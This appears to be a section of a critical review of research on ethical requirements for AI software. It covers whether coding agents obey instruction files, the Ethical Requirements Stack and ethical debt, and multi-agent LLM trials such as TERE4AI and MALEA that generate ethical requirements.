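Neither study tested whether agents obey ethical instructions, and research on instructions in general gives reason for doubt. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) checked 2,053 instructions against the code that agents later produced. The agents always followed 54.4% of the instructions and never followed 37.3%. These figures are rough, because many instructions applied to only a few code changes and some of the automated checks were faulty. Voria and colleagues also had to exclude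 instructions that leave no trace in the code, such as running a particular tool. Asking a human for approval, the most common kind of accountability rule in Gao and colleagues' sample, may often leave no trace either.

Wording also affects whether coding agents follow a rule. In *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave agents one rule in four versions. The rule, which was unrelated to ethics, was to put a marker comment in every function the agent changed. Claude Opus 5 complied in 78.0% of sessions when the rule was a direct instruction and in 64.2% when it began with "if".

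A user story always includes a reason, but the experiment gives mixed evidence on whether reasons help an agent. Adding a reason made almost no difference to Claude Opus 5's compliance, lowered Claude Sonnet 5's from 71.6% to 49.4%, and raised that of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, from 6.7% to 20.4%. A team that pastes its ethical user stories into an instruction file therefore cannot assume that the "so that" clause will help.

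Gao and colleagues suggest backing up written rules with permission settings that block actions such as reading a password file. These settings suit privacy better than fairness, because they cannot detect a biased result.

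## The Ethical Requirements Stack and its trials with language models

Abrahamsson and his colleagues designed the Ethical Requirements Stack to connect ethical user stories with the managers who decide what a team has time to build. It breaks a company's ethical aim into smaller and smaller pieces of work, following a scheme some agile companies already use to plan their products.

### Agile portfolio management

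Portfolio management means deciding which projects or products get a company's money and staff. *Governance of innovation project management* (Stettina, 2015) lists three goals: earning as much as possible from the portfolio, tying the projects to the company's strategy, and keeping them within the company's capacity. Traditional methods handle these decisions in fixed steps, which fits badly with agile development.

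Jarno Vähäniitty's thesis, *Towards agile product and portfolio management* (2012), proposed a framework for small software companies that links business decisions to development work. Agbese and colleagues built the stack on it, using four sizes of work:

- A **theme** is a broad strategic aim.
- An **epic** is a large body of work towards that aim, too big to carry out in one go.
- A **feature** is something the product can do.
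- A **story** is a piece of work small enough for one team.

Suppose the supplier of the library app wants to sell to more small-town libraries (theme). It might plan a cheaper edition (epic) that installs itself (feature), and ask a developer to let librarians import their member lists (story).

In 2015 Stettina found little empirical evaluation of such frameworks, including Vähäniitty's. Agbese and colleagues also mention critics who think the approach moves too fast and produces fragmented results, but they chose it because AI projects have to cope with changing demands.

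### The 2023 stack

The first version deals only with ethical risk, because the managers in the interviews kept bringing up risk. Each layer belongs to a group of people, who produce something for the next layer. The last column gives an invented example for the library app.

| Layer | Who is responsible | What they produce | Library example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theme | Executives | A central theme of ethical risk | Members' reading habits must stay private |
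| Epic | Middle managers | A management plan with priorities and resources | Review every product that stores loan records |
| Feature | Operations | A risk assessment report | What could go wrong when members delete their loans |
| Story | Teams | A risk register | Backups keep deleted loans for 90 days |

Information also travels back up the stack. The team's register updates the assessment report, which updates the management plan, so a developer's discovery about the backups should reach a manager who can pay for a new backup system. This is the stack's main advantage over ECCOLA and ethical user stories, which record a concern but give nobody above the team a particular reason to read it.

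However, executives define the theme in terms of business risks, so the stack, like the business case, leaves out harms that cost the company nothing. Agbese and colleagues also admit that the stack does not explain how managers should identify ethical requirements. This is a serious gap because noticing what belongs in a risk register is harder than filling one in, which companies already know how to do.

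A short companion paper, *Ethical Requirements Stack* (Agbese, Mohanani and colleagues, 2023), drops the restriction to risk. It proposes that executives identify the requirements using an ethical framework or tool, and outlines a tutorial on doing so with ECCOLA and ChatGPT.

### Ethical debt

Agbese, Rousi and Abrahamsson presented a new version of this idea at a 2025 conference and published it in *The Ethical Requirements Stack* (2026). They want it to reduce "ethical debt", a term modelled on technical debt, which is the extra work that shortcuts in software create later. Ethical debt builds up when a team postpones ethical issues, only partly addresses them or handles them inconsistently.

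For example, the library app's developers might launch it without checking the suggestions for readers of a minority language. If the app then learns from what members borrow, a year of poor suggestions becomes part of its training data. *Characterizing Technical Debt and Antipatterns in AI-Based Systems* (2021), a review of 21 studies, found "ethics debt" in six of them. According to the review, a system can meet all its technical requirements and still carry this debt, and minor changes to data or software usually cannot remove it.

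The comparison with technical debt is limited because the two kinds of debt usually affect different people. Technical debt slows down a company's own developers, which gives managers a reason to reduce it. In the library example, ethical debt affects the members instead. Casey Fiesler, a technology ethics researcher, points out in the World Economic Forum's *As AI develops rapidly, what is the future ethical cost?* (2023) that the people who incur ethical debt are rarely the ones who suffer its consequences.

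Agbese and colleagues list reducing ethical debt as one of their contributions, but they did not measure ethical debt, and their trial had no running product in which it could build up.

### From GDPR compliance to a delete button

In the 2026 version, the layers are degrees of detail rather than levels of management. A theme is now a broad ethical principle, an epic is a strategic objective, a feature is a function of the system, and a story is a development step.

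The new version also gives a procedure for finding requirements. Participants identify concerns with ECCOLA cards, write ethical user stories, turn these into system requirements and refine the wording. ChatGPT can help generate the requirements. In one example, a user's wish to keep fitness data private becomes the requirement that users can delete their data at any time. Deletion covers only part of privacy, because an app that offers it could already have shared the data with an advertiser.

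Agbese and colleagues illustrate the four layers with privacy:

| Layer | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Theme | Ensure GDPR compliance, including consent and deletion mechanisms |
| Epic | Users can revoke their consent to data collection at any time |
| Feature | User-friendly consent screens with permission controls |
| Story | Users can view, modify or delete their data at any time |

The links between the layers are loose. The feature fits the epic, since consent screens help people revoke consent. The story fits neither, because viewing and deleting data is not part of a consent screen, and revoking consent to future collection is different from deleting what the app already holds. The story belongs under the theme's "deletion mechanisms", with an epic of its own. This matters because Agbese and colleagues present traceability from theme to story as one of the stack's main benefits. The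 requirements also don't get steadily easier to test on the way down, since "user-friendly" is vaguer than "at any time".

The theme itself is a legal duty rather than an ethical principle, and the Finnish managers had also understood privacy as a legal duty. In 2023, Agbese and colleagues warned that treating ethical requirements as regulation leaves part of them out. A theme such as "people decide who learns about their health" would still lead to requirements for consent and deletion, but it might also prompt a team to ask whether a shared running route reveals where someone lives.

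The privacy example alone doesn't show that the whole stack reduces ethics to law. Privacy is the area that has the most ready-made legal requirements, and the workshops also covered topics such as effects on society. But the stack has no safeguard against such a reduction, because whoever writes the theme decides how much ethics there is to break down.

### Ten researchers, ChatGPT and a fitness app

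For the trial, ten researchers took part in two workshops of about three hours each. Five worked in software engineering, four in information systems and one in cybersecurity. They played managers, developers and other stakeholders planning a fitness app that collects health data from watches and phones.

They used seven ECCOLA cards, which covered stakeholder analysis, communication, documenting trade-offs, privacy and data, human oversight, effects on society, and keeping or disposing of records. They used none from the deck's themes of fairness, safety and security, or accountability, so no card prompted anyone to ask whether the tracker measures heart rate equally well on all skin tones.

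ChatGPT worked from the app's description, the cards and the user stories that people had written. Its first answers mixed user stories with vague suggestions, so the researchers told it to keep to the ethical theme and to write actionable requirements, not user stories. Together, people and ChatGPT produced 869 requirements.

| | People | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 249 | 620 |
| Topic with most emphasis | Communication | Privacy and data |
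| Layers with most requirements | Themes and epics | Stories |
| Shared gap | Stakeholder analysis | Stakeholder analysis |

Agbese and colleagues see ChatGPT and people as complementary, with ChatGPT supplying breadth and concrete detail and people supplying context and judgement. This division may partly reflect the instructions, since the researchers had told ChatGPT to be actionable, and actionable requirements belong in the story layer.

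ChatGPT's larger total is also weak evidence of breadth, because counts don't measure quality or repetition. *From Reviews to Requirements* (2026) tested three older language models and found that they wrote readable, well-formed user stories but often produced overlapping ones from similar app reviews. *Adapt the Object to the Subject* (2026) summarises a study by Quattrocchi and colleagues in which models matched people's coverage and style but wrote less varied stories, whatever the model's size. In the workshops, ChatGPT also had some of the people's stories to start from, so the two totals are not independent.

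Checking ChatGPT's 620 requirements at one minute each would take a person more than ten hours, compared with about six hours for both workshops. Agbese and colleagues acknowledge that reviewing the output, including irrelevant or invented requirements, can strain a development team.

The neglect of stakeholder analysis may partly come from the method. The stakeholder analysis card is meant to identify whom a system affects, which naturally produces a list of people rather than a software requirement. ChatGPT sometimes misread the card as an ethical principle. Still, a team that never considers its users' insurers or employers is unlikely to write requirements about what those parties may learn.

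Agbese and colleagues call the workshops exploratory demonstrations and not a formal validation, but they also list an "empirical evaluation" of the stack "in practice" among their contributions. The more modest description is right, because no practitioners took part and nobody deployed an app.

The trial also tested the steps for finding requirements more than the stack itself. The researchers sorted the results into layers in a spreadsheet, but they did not compare this with a plain list or track how well the layers worked as changes arose over a longer project. Because researchers played every role, the workshops could not show whether a team's concerns would reach real executives.

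### Two developers and an ethicist

Abrahamsson also worked on a system in which language models discuss a project with each other. De Cerqueira, Agbese and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Can We Trust AI Agents?*, which they presented at a technology ethics conference in November 2025. They used three copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, two as senior Python developers and one as an AI ethicist. The agents took turns for five rounds, and each received the whole conversation so far. They were instructed to structure each contribution as a reply, reflection, code and critique.

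The projects came from three real incidents: an Amazon recruiting tool that ranked women lower, AI-generated fake news about Black celebrities, and software that labelled pictures of Black people as gorillas. The agents had to develop a fair recruitment tool, a deepfake detector and a respectful image classifier. The researchers ran each project three times.

Each conversation was about 2,000 lines long, compared with about 80 lines from a single prompt to ChatGPT. The abstract describes the 2,000 lines as code, but the conclusion describes them as text that includes code and documentation. The results section supports the conclusion's description and reports that the single prompt produced no code.

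This comparison favours the agents for reasons unrelated to ethics. The three agents made 15 contributions over five rounds, averaging roughly 130 lines per contribution. The agents also had instructions to write code, while ChatGPT received only the project description. The single prompt went to a different model, GPT-4o, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the discussion.

De Cerqueira and colleagues also report that the agents covered more ethical issues, such as bias detection, user consent and compliance with the EU's AI Act. But GPT-4o identified these themes, and no person checked its analysis. The mention of the AI Act is unsurprising, because two of the three project descriptions and the ethicist's instructions had already mentioned it. A separate word analysis picked out function names such as "evaluate_bias", but the name does not show that the function detects bias.

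The researchers tried to run some of the code. They had to collect pieces from different parts of the conversation and install missing packages. One program tried to load its main components from a placeholder called "your_module". The researchers did not test whether the programs worked correctly or treated people fairly.

Newer models have surpassed both GPT-4o-mini and the version of ChatGPT used in the workshops, and would probably write better code and requirements, so the trials are a poor guide to what models can do today. But the comparisons would have the same flaws with any model.

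### Giving the agents the law

*Grounded Ethical AI*, by de Cerqueira, Khan and colleagues, presented a second prototype in November 2024 that could look up passages in the AI Act, the EU's ethics guidelines and ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI systems. It used retrieval-augmented generation, which supplies a model with relevant text before it answers. On the recruitment project, the agents found applicable sections of the Act, but some code lacked precise citations. De Cerqueira and colleagues write that later refinements reduced this problem, but they give no figures.

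In *TERE4AI* (2026), De Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues are more critical, reporting that some of the second prototype's legal citations were inaccurate, probably because the Act was too long for the model to process reliably and the search method lost the links between the Act's provisions. Their new tool stores the Act and the ethics guidelines as a network of linked passages. Four agents running on GPT-5.2 describe the planned system, classify its risk, write requirements and check them.

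For a hospital triage system, the tool produced 57 requirements. One requires a stop button or a similar way to interrupt the system, and a tester could check that. Another requires measures to detect, prevent and mitigate bias, but it largely repeats the law and still needs to be broken down into more specific requirements.

The legal references in the demonstration are unreliable. De Cerqueira and colleagues place the triage system under point 5(a) of the Act's list of high-risk uses, and elsewhere cite the same point for decisions on promotion and dismissal. In the Act, emergency triage is under point 5(d) and employment under point 4. They also cite Article 5(1)(c) as a ban on generating intimate images without consent, but that provision concerns social scoring. Whether the tool or the researchers made these mistakes, the new design was supposed to prevent errors of this kind.

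A language model also created the 590 links between the Act and the ethics guidelines, and no legal or ethics expert has validated them. The tool has yet to be properly tested. In his doctoral plan, *Trustworthy Requirements Generation for EU AI Act Compliance* (2026), de Cerqueira proposes to compare it with an unaided model, have legal experts review its output and study how developers use it. He expects to finish in August 2027.

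For now, the tool derives detailed requirements only for high-risk systems, so it would probably produce little for the library's suggestion app, however unfair the app's suggestions were.

### How many of an expert's requirements can agents find?

Asma Yamani and two colleagues in Saudi Arabia ran a more informative test without Abrahamsson. *Multi-Agent LLMs as Ethics Advocates for AI-Based Systems* describes their system, MALEA, which has four agents. One drafts ethical requirements, a second checks their quality, a third, the "ethics advocate", criticises them, and a fourth writes up the result. The quality checker comes from an earlier system that Abrahamsson co-developed.

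Yamani and colleagues interviewed one researcher for each of two AI systems, using ECCOLA cards on transparency, data and fairness. The interviews produced 21 ethical requirements. The team then checked how many of these MALEA found from a description of the system and compared the result with that of a single prompt to the same model, Gemini 1.5 Flash.

| System | Expert requirements | Found by MALEA | Found by single prompt |
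|---|---|---|---|
| Detector of fake Arabic reviews | 8 | 7 (87.5%) | 6 (75.0%) |
| Saudi Sign Language translator | 13 | 7 (53.8%) | 8 (61.5%) |
| Both | 21 | 14 (66.7%) | 14 (66.7%) |

Overall, the discussion between agents made no difference to this measure. Yet Yamani and colleagues conclude that MALEA did better, with 81% against 75%. They counted every generated requirement that matched one of the expert's, so several versions of the same requirement raise the score. MALEA's 30 matches covered only 14 different expert requirements.

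MALEA did add more relevant points that the experts had not mentioned. Yamani and colleagues counted 16, compared with five from the single prompt. MALEA's included an incident response plan and a way for people to opt out of having their data used. These additions are better evidence that such discussions help than the length of a conversation is, but the researchers judged relevance themselves and analysed only one run per system.

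Results can change from run to run. The single prompt once produced a requirement for training videos of women wearing hijabs and niqabs, which is sensible for a Saudi sign language app, but it did not do so consistently when the researchers repeated it. The experts' lists are also incomplete, since each came from one person in a short interview. Both approaches missed some basic requirements on those lists, including signed consent from everyone who appears in the sign language data.

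MALEA also made requirements more precise, for instance by setting a 72-hour limit for answering appeals against wrongly flagged reviews. A tester can check whether that limit is met, but no user or manager had agreed to it. Elsewhere MALEA left a placeholder for the largest acceptable difference between groups, which somebody would have to fill in. Yamani and colleagues had not told the agents when to leave a placeholder and when to fill in a value, so the model determined which decisions people would notice they had to make.
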